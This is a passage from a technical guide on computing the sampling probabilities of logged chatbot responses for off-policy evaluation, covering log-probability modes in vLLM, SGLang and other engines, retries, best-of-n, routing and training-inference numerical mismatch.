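| Mode | Value for the drawn token |
|---|---|
| `raw_logits` | 1.35 |
| `raw_logprobs` (the default) | −1.601 |
| `processed_logits` | 2.70 |
| `processed_logprobs` | −2.396 |

Only the last value is the logarithm of the token's propensity, 0.091. The default value corresponds to a probability of 0.202, which is 2.2 times the propensity. The mode applies to the whole server and a client cannot change it in a request, so the operator has to choose it before logging begins.

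Processed values are still wrong for greedy decoding, because vLLM's sampler code computes them for a temperature-zero request as if the temperature were 1. The leading token in the example would get −0.451. Greedy decoding picks the leading token with certainty, so the analyst should replace such values with 0.

The meaning of the field has also changed between versions. vLLM's original engine, V0, returned values after penalties and temperature, while its successor, V1, returned raw values. Version 0.9.1 offered no alternative, and a note in its code lists post-sampling values as still to be added. The processed modes came later, but at first they left out temperature and truncation. 22quinn (2025), in *[Sampler] Support returning final logprobs* redefined them to return the final values because reinforcement learning may need those. The project merged this change on 21 August 2025.

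A thread on vLLM's user forum, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, links the new definition to version 0.10.2. The developers of prime-rl, a reinforcement learning framework, had been using a custom sampler to get log-probabilities computed after temperature scaling. When they upgraded vLLM, their rewards got worse, and they suspected changes to the sampler, though not the fact that the values were now computed after truncation. Exporting the values from before truncation made no difference, and the cause turned out to be a bug in how their trainer loaded checkpoints. Steady training rewards are therefore weak evidence that the definition of the returned log-probabilities hasn't changed.

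A log that spans these upgrades can contain several quantities under one name, so each record should include the engine version and the mode. Even these may not identify the quantity, because when a request to vLLM 0.20.0 listed specific token IDs, the server computed the log-probabilities of those tokens and the drawn token from processed logits, even in raw mode. In the newer code, these values follow the server's mode.

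### Other engines and commercial services

SGLang, another open-source engine, returns log-probabilities computed after temperature scaling by default. Its *Environment variables* page describes these values as "post-sampling" and lists a variable, `SGLANG_RETURN_ORIGINAL_LOGPROB`, that switches to values computed before temperature scaling.

It is less clear whether SGLang's default log-probabilities include the effect of top-k and top-p. *Add rollout sampling-mask support*, a 2026 pull request by yitianlian for the training program slime, subtracts the logarithm of the total probability of the kept tokens from SGLang's log-probabilities. If these already included truncation, that total would be 1 and the subtraction would change nothing, so the code is written for values that don't include it. One unmerged pull request is weak evidence, so a company using SGLang should test this.

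Serving software can compute log-probabilities differently for prompt tokens than for generated ones. According to a code comment visible in inclusionAI's patch for SGLang 0.4.6, the engine normalises prompt log-probabilities without temperature or top-p. The easiest way to score a logged response under the target model is to send it as part of a prompt. If the numerator comes from prompt tokens and the denominator from generated ones, the weight is a raw probability divided by a tempered one. With two identical models at temperature 0.5, the leading token in the example would contribute a factor of 0.637/0.869, or 0.73, instead of the correct factor of 1.

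NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine can return the logits for every generated token through the `return_generation_logits` option, described in *Additional Outputs*. The analyst can then apply the sampler's adjustments, if there is room to store 180 megabytes per response. The `generate` function in Hugging Face's Transformers library has long been able to return both the model's logits, with `output_logits`, and the scores after temperature, truncation and other processing, with `output_scores`. The scores still need a log-softmax to convert them to log-probabilities.

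OpenAI describes its `logprobs` option as returning the log-probabilities of each output token in the message's content, and doesn't mention temperature or top-p. As worded, the option covers only visible text, which would leave out hidden reasoning and probably the end token. The sum of the returned values would then be missing some terms of the full log-propensity. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

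OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five alternatives per position, but the limit is now 20. vLLM has the same limit by default. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, an operator can remove it at the risk of running out of memory. vLLM always adds the sampled token if it is not among the most likely. According to SGLang's *Sampling params*, SGLang can return any number of alternatives up to the whole vocabulary.

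The table shows the position as of December 2026. "Test" marks points that the descriptions above leave open.

| Software and field | After temperature? | After top-k and top-p? | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1, raw log-probabilities (default) | No | No | Drawn token plus up to 20 |
| vLLM before 0.10.2, processed | No | No | Drawn token plus up to 20 |
| vLLM from 0.10.2, processed | Yes | Yes | Drawn token plus up to 20 |
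| SGLang, default | Yes | Probably not; test | Up to the whole vocabulary |
| SGLang, original values | No | No | Up to the whole vocabulary |
| TensorRT-LLM, generation logits | No | No | Whole vocabulary |
| TensorRT-LLM, log-probabilities | Test | Test | Set in the request |
| Transformers, `output_logits` | No | No | Whole vocabulary |
| Transformers, `output_scores` | Yes | Yes | Whole vocabulary |
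| OpenAI Chat Completions | Test | Test | Content token plus up to 20 |

The test uses a few requests that each generate one token and return log-probabilities for several alternatives. The analyst sends the same prompt at temperature 1 and at 0.5 and compares the gap between the two likeliest tokens. In the example, the gap is 1.15 at temperature 1. At 0.5, it doubles to 2.30 if the values include temperature and stays the same if they don't. A third request, with top-k set to 2, tests for truncation. If the third-ranked token still has an ordinary log-probability, the values come from before truncation. Adding a logit bias of 1 to one token should change its gap to the others by 1 if the values include biases.

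### Settings that no request mentions

A request that omits the temperature may run at a temperature other than 1. Model developers often ship a file of recommended settings, `generation_config.json`, with the weights. By default, SGLang takes temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p from that file when the request omits them. vLLM also loads the file by default. In the Megatron-LM case described earlier, the top-k of 20 came from such a file because the request did not set top-k.

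Suppose the client code omits the temperature and the file sets it to 0.5, but the analyst assumes 1. The analyst then computes a propensity of 0.202 for the runner-up in the example, when the true value without truncation is 0.087. Replacing the model can also change the file, so the same client code may then sample with different settings. Operators can avoid both problems by sending every setting explicitly, or by starting SGLang with `--sampling-defaults openai` or vLLM with `--generation-config vllm`. vLLM's `--override-generation-config` flag also changes the defaults from the command line, so a copy of the model's file is not enough to establish which settings applied. The log should record the values that the engine used.

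The server can also limit response length. If the model's file sets a maximum number of new tokens, vLLM applies it to every request. SGLang has an environment variable that cuts longer requests down to a fixed limit. A response truncated by either limit can look finished, but it has no end token to count.

Custom code can also alter the logits. In vLLM V1, an operator can load such code for the whole server at startup, but individual requests can no longer supply it. vLLM's newest sampler also adjusts the logits when a request has a budget for reasoning tokens, presumably to force the marker that ends the reasoning. If the model gave that marker a raw probability of 0.001 and the sampler forced it, the raw value would understate the response's propensity by a factor of 1,000. Processed values include both kinds of adjustment.

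In SGLang, the same seed gives the same tokens as long as the logits are the same, so an application that sends one seed with every request has essentially one possible response per context. The product of the token probabilities is still the correct response probability averaged over seeds, but the log contains only one seed, so errors may not average out as the log grows. Leaving the seed unset or varying it is safer.

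### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The exact version leaves the propensity unchanged. Let $p$ be the large model's sampler distribution at one step and $q$ the small model's. The software accepts a drafted token $i$ with probability $\min(1, p_i/q_i)$. If it rejects the draft, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p_i - q_i)$. The probability of ending up with token $i$ is

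$$\min(p_i, q_i) + \big(p_i - \min(p_i, q_i)\big) = p_i$$

The second term simplifies because the probability of a rejection equals the normalizing constant of the replacement distribution, so the two cancel. The propensity is therefore the product of the large model's token probabilities and does not depend on the small model's.

Some variants of speculative decoding accept drafts more freely to gain speed. Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities $p$ of 0.6 and 0.4, the small model gives them probabilities $q$ of 0.2 and 0.8, and the software accepts any draft with $p$ of at least 0.3. It then accepts every draft, so the first token appears 20% of the time rather than 60%. The correct propensity depends on the small model's probabilities and the acceptance rule, so the log would need to contain both.

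Turning on speculative decoding may also change which settings apply. NVIDIA's *Sampling* notes that TensorRT-LLM supports fewer sampling options with speculative decoders such as MTP and Eagle-3.

### Retries and filters

The token product is the probability that the model writes a draft. It is not the probability that a user sees it if the application checks drafts and sometimes asks for another. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that a draft passes the check in context $x$. If the application retries until one passes, the propensity of a response that passes is

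$$\mu_{\text{retry}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\alpha(x)}$$

Many applications stop after $m$ attempts and show the last draft regardless. A response that passes then has propensity

$$\mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{1 - (1 - \alpha(x))^m}{\alpha(x)}$$

and one that fails has propensity $\mu(y \mid x)\,(1 - \alpha(x))^{m-1}$. Here is an example in which the check rejects malformed output:

| Draft | Token product | Retry until one passes | At most two attempts |
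|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Long answer | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.36 |
| Malformed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The self-normalised estimator does not cancel $\alpha$, because the pass rate varies between contexts. If 40% of drafts pass in another context, the token product there is too low by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.25 here.

With unlimited retries, the correct weight is $\alpha(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, which is easy to apply if the log records the number of attempts. The analyst can keep the ordinary weight $\pi/\mu$ for responses that passed on the first attempt, give the rest zero weight, and still divide by the total number of responses. In a given context, the number of attempts is independent of which response finally passes, so this has the same effect on average as multiplying every weight by $\alpha(x)$. Little data is lost if most drafts pass the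 first time.

If the target policy has the same check, its probability in the numerator is $\pi(y \mid x)/\alpha_\pi(x)$, where $\alpha_\pi(x)$ is the target's pass rate for prompt $x$. The analyst can estimate that rate by sampling drafts from the target and running the check on them. If the target will run without the check, the responses that the check always blocked are outside the log's support.

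If a company deletes flagged conversations from its log instead of retrying the responses, the token product is still the correct propensity for the remaining responses, provided that the $n$ in the inverse propensity estimator counts the deleted ones. The estimator then assigns zero feedback to the deleted responses, so the analyst has to bound their contribution, as in the case of missing support.

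### Best-of-n

Some applications generate several drafts, score them with another model and show the best. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh draft in the same context scores below $y$. Any particular text has a tiny probability, so ties hardly matter, and the propensity with $n$ drafts is approximately

$$n\, \mu(y \mid x)\, F(y)^{n-1}$$

One of the $n$ drafts must be $y$, and the other $n-1$ must score lower. Token log-probabilities contain no information about $F$, which depends on the scores of all the other responses the model might have written to that prompt.

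With five drafts, a response's propensity is 0.31 times the token product if its score is at the median and 4.1 times if its score is at the 95th percentile. Using the token product therefore overweights the higher-scoring response by a factor of 13 relative to the median one. Users presumably prefer high-scoring responses, so the error makes the target look better than it is.

The analyst cannot estimate $F$ directly from the rejected drafts in the log, because those drafts were selected for scoring lower than $y$. The analyst needs new drafts from the old model for the same prompt. If 45 of 50 new drafts score below $y$, the estimate of $F$ is 0.9, and for $n = 5$ the factor is 5 × 0.9⁴, or 3.3. Raising the estimate to a power magnifies its error.

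There is an exact alternative if the target policy will also use $n$ drafts and the same scorer. The analyst can treat all $n$ drafts as part of the action, as with hidden reasoning, and multiply their ratios:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\mu(y_k \mid x)}$$

This requires logging every draft, including the rejected ones. The weights vary much more than they do for a single draft, so the method is practical only for short responses or very similar models.

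Selection can also happen inside the serving engine. Mintlify's *Sampling params*, a guide to TensorRT-LLM, gives an example in which the engine generates five candidates and returns the best three. vLLM V1 removed the `best_of` setting because few people used it, but logs from V0 may contain responses selected this way.

### Routing between models

A service may also send requests to different model versions. If version $v$ receives a request with probability $\rho(v \mid x)$, the propensity is a mixture:

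$$\mu(y \mid x) = \sum_v \rho(v \mid x)\, \mu_v(y \mid x)$$

Suppose 90% of requests go to version A and 10% to version B, and a response has a log-probability of −200 under A and −180 under B. The response's log-probability under the mixture is −182.3, and nearly all of its probability comes from B. An analyst who assumes that A generated every response makes the weight about 49 million times too large. The mixture should be computed with log-sum-exp, as in the softmax, because both probabilities may underflow.

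If the log records which version answered, dividing by that version's probability alone also gives an unbiased estimate, as long as every version that receives requests can produce every response the target can. Dividing by the mixture probability requires only that at least one of those versions can produce each such response, which is the support condition for Agarwal and colleagues' balanced estimator. It also avoids the huge weight that results when a version produces a response to which it assigned very low probability.

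A router may send coding questions to one model and everything else to another. Then $\rho$ is 1 or 0 in each context, and the propensity is that of the model that answered. A router that uses information missing from the log, such as whether the user pays, can cause the same bias as letting users choose their own model.

Fallbacks combine routing with retries. If model 2 answers only when model 1's draft fails a check, the propensity is

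$$\mu(y \mid x) = a(y)\, \mu_1(y \mid x) + (1 - \alpha_1(x))\, \mu_2(y \mid x)$$

where $a(y)$ is 1 if $y$ passes the check and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha_1$ is model 1's pass rate.

### When the interface returns too little

When collecting a new log, the simplest remedy is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation, penalties, biases or masks. The raw and sampler log-probabilities are then equal, so it doesn't matter which the interface returns.

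If the service truncates sampling and returns a long enough list of likely tokens, the analyst can rebuild the kept set from that list. The slime pull request at first asked SGLang for 256 tokens per step and filtered them afterwards. Automated reviewers pointed out that a list that is too short can omit the sampled token, in which case the total probability of the kept set is also wrong. Later commits patched SGLang to return exactly the tokens that top-p keeps. When top-k and top-p are both on, the code applies each test separately and keeps the tokens that pass both. This matches an engine that applies the two tests jointly, but it can keep too many tokens if the engine applies top-k first.

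Some interfaces return a placeholder such as −9999 when the drawn token is not among those listed. Adding it to the sum would make the weight far too large. The drawn token's raw probability can be no higher than that of the last token on the list, but the list gives no lower limit. Dropping such responses would bias the logged data towards predictable text.

A company that has the model's weights can rescore the log if the interface returned no log-probabilities. SGLang accepts token IDs as a prompt and can return log-probabilities from a chosen position onwards, so a request can score only the response. It can also return the log-probabilities of a separate list of tokens for each position. If each list is the logged kept set, a single request returns all the values required for mask replay at temperature 1. vLLM can score prompts too, but it recomputes the whole prompt each time without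 using its cache of earlier computations, so scoring long conversations takes a lot of compute.

Without the model's weights or any log-probabilities, an analyst cannot compute the propensity of a free-text response. The analyst can only estimate propensities for broader categories of response, by sampling from the old service while it is still running. If 20 of 200 new responses to a prompt are refusals, the propensity of a refusal to that prompt is about 0.10. Importance weights based on such categories are valid only if users would rate the two models' responses within each category equally on average. That may be a reasonable assumption for refusals, but it fails for ordinary answers if the new model writes better ones.

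## When the scored model and the served model give different probabilities

Rescoring only approximates the log-probabilities that the server computed, even if the weights, prompt and settings are identical. Reinforcement learning researchers call this discrepancy training-inference mismatch. Most of the measurements below come from training models on maths and number puzzles. The same causes apply to chatbot logs, but the discrepancies may be larger or smaller.

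### Why identical weights give different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, which makes these errors much smaller, but a model adds billions of products and rounds many intermediate results to 16 bits.

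Kernels, the GPU routines that carry out operations, split long sums into parts that run in parallel. The split often depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, so a response's log-probabilities can depend on how many other people are using the service. In an article that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines Lab called this variation in load, and therefore in batch size, the primary reason why services give varying answers to the same prompt.

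*Detent* (2026) traces how the batch affects the arithmetic. In the attention kernel FlashAttention-3, the number of parts a sum is split into and the size of the block of data processed at a time both depend on the batch. The algorithm that combines results from several GPUs depends on how much data the batch sends. In one comparison, two block sizes gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

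Rescoring also uses different kernels from generation. A server generates one token at a time and reuses cached computations (decoding), while rescoring processes the whole response in one pass (prefill). Wang (2026), in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, adds the type of GPU and the number of GPUs sharing the model as causes of the mismatch.

Precision is another cause. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) explains how two programs can differ even if both nominally run in bfloat16. When a model applies two operations in a row, one program may round the intermediate result to bfloat16 and store it, while the other performs both operations in a single kernel and keeps that result in 32 bits. Both return a bfloat16 number, but the two numbers can differ. Programs may also use different precision in the final layer, which produces the logits. Many servers store the weights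 or the cache in 8 bits to save memory, which changes the probabilities much more.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a model in vLLM and in Hugging Face's Transformers with the same weights. The two programs selected the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of 6,000 positions in the model's responses, and their selections differed in 3.69 layers on average.

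### Mistakes that look like rounding

A large gap may come from a setup mistake rather than rounding, such as loading the wrong checkpoint (saved version of the weights), leaving out an adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises a model), or using a different chat template or system prompt. The analyst should correct any such mistakes before considering the numerical remedies below.

The size of the gap is a clue. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of different weights from that of different software. Let $q$ be the server's probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability with the server's weights, and $p_{\text{new}}$ the trainer's probability with its current weights. Then

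$$\log p_{\text{new}} - \log q = (\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}) + (\log p_{\text{old}} - \log q)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the weights and the second is the effect of the software. With a bfloat16 server, the software effect stayed below 0.001 nats per token. In one set-up where the server kept its initial weights while training continued, the weights effect averaged between 0.37 and 0.66 nats per token after 20 updates. An average gap of several tenths of a nat therefore suggests that the two models have different weights.

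Scoring a response with the wrong prompt may substantially change the probabilities of only a few tokens. Suppose the operator told the assistant to answer in French and the analyst omits that instruction. The probability of "Oui" as the first token might fall from 0.6 to 0.001, which lowers its log-probability by 6.4 nats. The probabilities of later tokens would change much less, because those tokens follow text that is already in French.

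### How large the differences are

Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) drew attention to the mismatch. They loaded a dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into vLLM and into FSDP, a training system. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. An analyst who used the FSDP value as the denominator would get an infinite weight for a token that vLLM was certain to generate. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, also found tokens whose probabilities differed by 0.9 or more at the start of training.

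Such extremes are rare, and the average gap is usually small. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, compares SGLang with Megatron on a 4-billion-parameter model. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues scored the same text with the same training program in 32-bit precision and in bfloat16.

| Study | Comparison | Average gap per token, in nats |
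|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | vLLM and Transformers, both bfloat16 | 0.0004 to 0.0007 (net) |
| Li and colleagues | 8-bit vLLM server and bfloat16 trainer | about 0.02 (net) |
| *Relax* | SGLang and Megatron, both bfloat16 | 0.0122 (absolute) |
| Dirhoussi and colleagues | 32-bit and bfloat16 scoring | 0.076 (absolute) |

Positive and negative gaps cancel in the net figures, so these are much smaller than the absolute ones. If the gaps are normally distributed with a small standard deviation $s$, the net average is about $s^2/2$ and the absolute average is about $0.8s$. A net average of 0.0005 then corresponds to an absolute average of about 0.025, so the bfloat16 results in the first and third rows are broadly similar.

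The net gap also has a predictable sign, because the average of $\log q - \log p$ over tokens the server sampled estimates the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. Rescored probabilities are therefore too low on average for text the server sampled, and dividing by them tends to make importance weights too large. Li and colleagues found that the gap for the 8-bit server totaled 8.9 nats on long responses, a factor of about 7,300 in probability.

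The gaps are largest for tokens that the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues show this with an identity. If $p$ is the rescored probability of a token and $q$ is the server's, then

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

They found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is. But an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 gives a ratio of 1.28 when $p$ is 0.2 and only 1.0003 when $p$ is 0.999. A chatbot that writes stories may show more mismatch than one that does arithmetic, because more of its tokens are uncertain.

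Mixture-of-experts models have far more outliers. Yu and colleagues compared about 12 million tokens from each of two models and found that the largest $|\varepsilon|$ was 2.13 for a model without experts and 19.38 for a model with them. A shift of 2.13 can move a probability from 0.26 to 0.74, but not from 0 to 1. Their calculation excludes tokens whose probability rounds to exactly 1 in either program, so it may miss cases like Yao and colleagues'. Still, if a probability shifts from 0 to 1 in a model without experts, the analyst should look for a simple mistake first.

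### An engine with no mismatch

A reinforcement learning run that collapses while the mismatch grows may have failed for another reason. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the mismatch's effect with VeXact, a serving engine that runs the same model code as the trainer. Its kernels add numbers in a fixed order regardless of the batch, and its log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

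With vLLM as the serving engine, the average token gap was small, but the largest gaps in a batch reached about 1.0 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. For example, vLLM and the trainer nearly agreed on most tokens in a sentence that begins "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At "that", however, vLLM's most likely token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 0.56.

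The study then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with each engine. The reward on held-out competition problems peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.067 with vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact. Only the engine differed between the runs, which is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin training.

A further experiment, on a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared recording with rescoring. The training method divides each token's new probability by its old one, which can come from the server's record or be recalculated by the trainer. Training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recalculated old probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, and eventually collapsed to almost zero. With vLLM and recorded old probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse.

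Recorded denominators weren't enough because the trainer still computed the numerators and the direction of each update. It was improving its own version of the model, and some of the improvement didn't carry over to vLLM's version. Evaluation involves no updates, so this failure isn't a reason to avoid recording denominators in a chat log, but it shows that the numerator can come from a slightly different model than the one users will get.

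### Which number belongs where

The denominator should be the sampler probability recorded by the serving stack (the engine, its kernels, the hardware and the precision), even though that probability depends on the batch the request was in. Dividing by this batch-specific probability is valid for the same reason that an analyst can divide by the probability of the model version that answered, provided that the batch affects the user's feedback only through the response.

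The numerator should come from the stack that would serve the target policy, but an error there does less damage. Let $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the probabilities that some other stack gives for the logging and target models. With the wrong numerator and the right denominator, the expected value in a given context is

$$\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \tilde\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

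If only the numerator is wrong, the estimate is of the feedback that the target would receive if the other stack served it. A wrong propensity in the denominator multiplies each response's contribution by $\mu/\tilde\mu$, and the result generally isn't the value of any policy. If the target is the logging policy itself, the average weight is $\sum_y \mu^2/\tilde\mu$, which exceeds 1 whenever the two stacks give different probabilities.

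Suppose the server gives response A a probability of 0.6 and response B a probability of 0.4, while another stack gives each 0.5. Users approve of A 30% of the time and of B 90% of the time. The target is the same model on the same server, so the true approval rate is 0.54.

| Numerator from | Denominator from | Estimate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Server | 0.540 | 1 |
| Other stack | Server | 0.600 | 1 |
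| Server | Other stack | 0.504 | 1.04 |
| Other stack | Other stack | 0.540 | 1 |

The second estimate is exactly right for a model that gives each response half the time. How close it is to the answer the company wants depends on how much the stack affects response quality. Qi and colleagues tested one model in three precisions on two maths competitions. With long responses allowed, its scores in bfloat16, 16-bit floating point and 32-bit floating point were 62.35, 63.10 and 62.42 on one competition and 29.90, 30.94 and 28.44 on the other. If precision affects user ratings as little as it affects these scores, taking the numerator from a different 16-bit stack causes little bias. But if the company will serve the target in 8 bits, the analyst should score it with the 8-bit weights.

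Aghajohari and colleagues argue for training the sampler because it is the version people will use, and the same reason supports scoring with the target's serving stack. Even with the right engine, the numerator cannot be exact, because the target did not generate the logged response and the engine has to score it by prefill. *Vosti* (2026) tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode across different batch sizes, prefill and decoding, and cache reuse, and found mismatched logits in both. The remaining error is in the numerator, where it is less harmful.

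The last row of the table is an exception. Its numerator and denominator are the same wrong number, so their errors cancel exactly. This happens only because the two models are identical.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | Can it help an existing log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording sampler log-probabilities | All numerical error in the denominator | 4 bytes per token | No |
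| Batch-invariant kernels | The effect of other requests | From almost nothing to over twice the latency | No |
| 32-bit final layer | Rounding in the last step | Changes to both programs | Only if the server used one |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Most rounding differences | Risk of overflow | No |
| Replaying expert routing | Disagreement over experts | About 100 bytes per token | Only if the server saved its choices |
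| Truncated importance sampling | Nothing, but it limits large ratios | Bias | No |

Recording each token's log-probability during sampling is the remedy with the least overhead, and the only one that makes the denominator exact. A 300-token response needs 1.2 kilobytes of storage, whereas rescoring takes another pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds 25% overhead to training. The recorded values must be the sampler's log-probabilities after truncation, not the model's raw ones. Recording does not make the numerator more accurate.

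Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever else the server is processing. They make a server's results repeatable, but a different engine can still produce different results. VeXact needed both batch-invariant kernels and shared model code. For a chat log, batch-invariant kernels are mainly useful for recomputing quantities the company did not save, as long as it keeps the old software and hardware.

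How much batch invariance slows a server depends on the method. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled latency with batches of four requests. Its own method keeps the ordinary kernels and always gives them a batch of the same shape, which raised latency by 5.4% to 6.9%. *CoRun* (2026) also pads batches to a repeatable shape. Detent fixes the information the software uses to choose its kernels, and describes its speed as near that of an unmodified server. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports negligible decoding overhead from kernels DeepSeek designed to give identical bits in training and serving. A company that uses vLLM's built-in mode may still see its latency more than double.

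A 32-bit final layer removes only part of the rounding error. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using one in both the trainer and the server, then adding more 32-bit operations until their outputs matched closely enough for stable training. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 32-bit final layer alone did not prevent training collapse.

Stable training is weak evidence that propensities are accurate. Ke and colleagues prevented training collapse in four models by making the trainer and server round at the same points in three parts of the network. In the three models they measured at fixed weights, this reduced the net gap by only 9% to 26%, which would barely improve a rescored propensity.

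FP16 uses the same number of bits as bfloat16 but stores numbers with eight times finer precision. Qi and colleagues found that using it for both generation and scoring made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller, with no loss of speed. In *Relax*, FP16 reduced the average absolute gap per token from 0.0122 to 0.0016. However, the largest number FP16 can store is about 66,000, so very large intermediate values can overflow. Running only the server in 32 bits also stabilised training in Qi and colleagues' tests, but made generation nearly three times slower.

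Results from training with FP16 are mixed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that an FP16 run collapsed much as a bfloat16 run did. The ZAYA1 developers tried FP16 and returned to bfloat16 with selected 32-bit operations. These results don't contradict the measured reductions in the gap, since training can collapse for other reasons. For evaluation, the size of the gap is what matters, and FP16 reduces it. However, the server has to use FP16 when it creates the log, because rescoring a bfloat16 log in FP16 doesn't recover the probabilities that the server used.

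Routing replay applies only to mixture-of-experts models. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes it as recording which experts the server used and having the trainer use the same ones. Yu and colleagues' model uses four experts in each of 24 layers, so the record takes 96 bytes per token if each expert choice takes one byte. The expert choices for the prompt tokens are needed too, because they affect everything that follows.

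Their measurements suggest that replay would reduce the difference between the two programs but not eliminate it. Over the most likely tokens at each position, the standard deviation of the difference in log-probability was 0.343 where the programs selected different experts and 0.240 where they selected the same experts in every layer. For a similar model without experts, it was 0.079. Some of the remaining difference may come from mismatched expert selections at earlier tokens, which full replay would also remove. In evaluation, replay is useful for rescoring the old model, but it cannot supply the numerator, because the target model's router selects its own experts.

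### Why capping ratios is a poor fit for evaluation

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling to limit the damage from mismatch in training. (It has nothing to do with truncated sampling.) For each token, the trainer multiplies the update by

$$\min\left(\frac{p}{q},\, C\right)$$

where $p$ is the trainer's probability, $q$ is the server's, and $C$ is a cap, often 2. Without the cap, a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate an update. The cap prevents this but introduces bias. The published version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the method also preserved performance when the server ran in 8 bits.

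Later tests of truncated importance sampling gave mixed results. With an 8-bit server, Li and colleagues' model solved 26.4% of test puzzles after uncorrected training and 43.2% with truncated importance sampling, compared with 46.5% when there was no mismatch. On a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues got an average accuracy of 31.0% without correction, 31.4% with importance ratios capped at 2, and 32.5% with uncapped ratios. A cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident did best, at 34.8%. Aghajohari and colleagues found that adding truncated importance sampling to another correction stopped a mixture-of-experts model from improving.

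Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead discard whole responses whose ratio is too large. In the VeXact study, capping tokens and discarding responses together came closest to training without mismatch.

Capping is still unsuitable for evaluation. A large ratio $p/q$ is usually a numerical error because it compares two versions of the same model, but a large importance weight may be correct because it compares two different models. In the opening example with responses A and B, the correct weight for B was 2.5, and capping it at 2 would lower the estimated approval rate from 0.60 to 0.51. Discarding responses with large weights would be worse, because it would remove B and leave an estimate of 0.15. The cap also requires the server's recorded probability $q$, and an analyst who has $q$ can use it as the denominator of the importance weight.

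### When the old stack no longer exists

A company that has retired its old server doesn't need to bring it back if it recorded the sampler log-probabilities. If it kept only the weights and the text or token IDs, it has to rescore the responses on a stack that can at best imitate the old one.

According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a reconstruction of the old server has to match its attention code, GPU type, use of prefill or decoding, batch size, and way of splitting the model across GPUs. Some differences are harmless; for example, updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 did not change results on the A100 chips in the study. The old batch sizes are probably lost, so even a good reconstruction will be approximate unless the old server used batch-invariant kernels.

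If the company cannot rebuild the stack, it should at least match the old precision, even when a higher one is available, because the propensity is the probability that the old server used, including its rounding errors. In Dirhoussi and colleagues' comparison, scoring in 32 bits differed from scoring in bfloat16 by 0.076 nats per token on average and by up to 3.05 nats for a single token. The gap was exactly zero when both passes used bfloat16, but they ran in the same program, so a real log would still have gaps from other software differences. Ke and colleagues also found that keeping one part of an 8-billion-parameter model in 32 bits during rescoring increased its net gap from vLLM by 11%.

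With a rescored denominator, the analyst has to reconsider where the numerator should come from. Let $e_\mu$ be the rescoring stack's error in the old model's log-probability for a response, and $e_\pi$ its error for the target, measured against the stack that would serve the target. If the numerator comes from the target's serving stack, the log-weight is off by $-e_\mu$. If both numbers come from the rescoring stack, it is off by $e_\pi - e_\mu$. Suppose both errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$. Then

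$$\mathrm{Var}(e_\pi - e_\mu) = 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. If the target has the same weights as the old model and differs only in its sampling settings, the errors are nearly identical, so the analyst should score both on the same stack. For two unrelated models, $\rho$ is probably low, and scoring both on the rescoring stack could nearly double the error variance.

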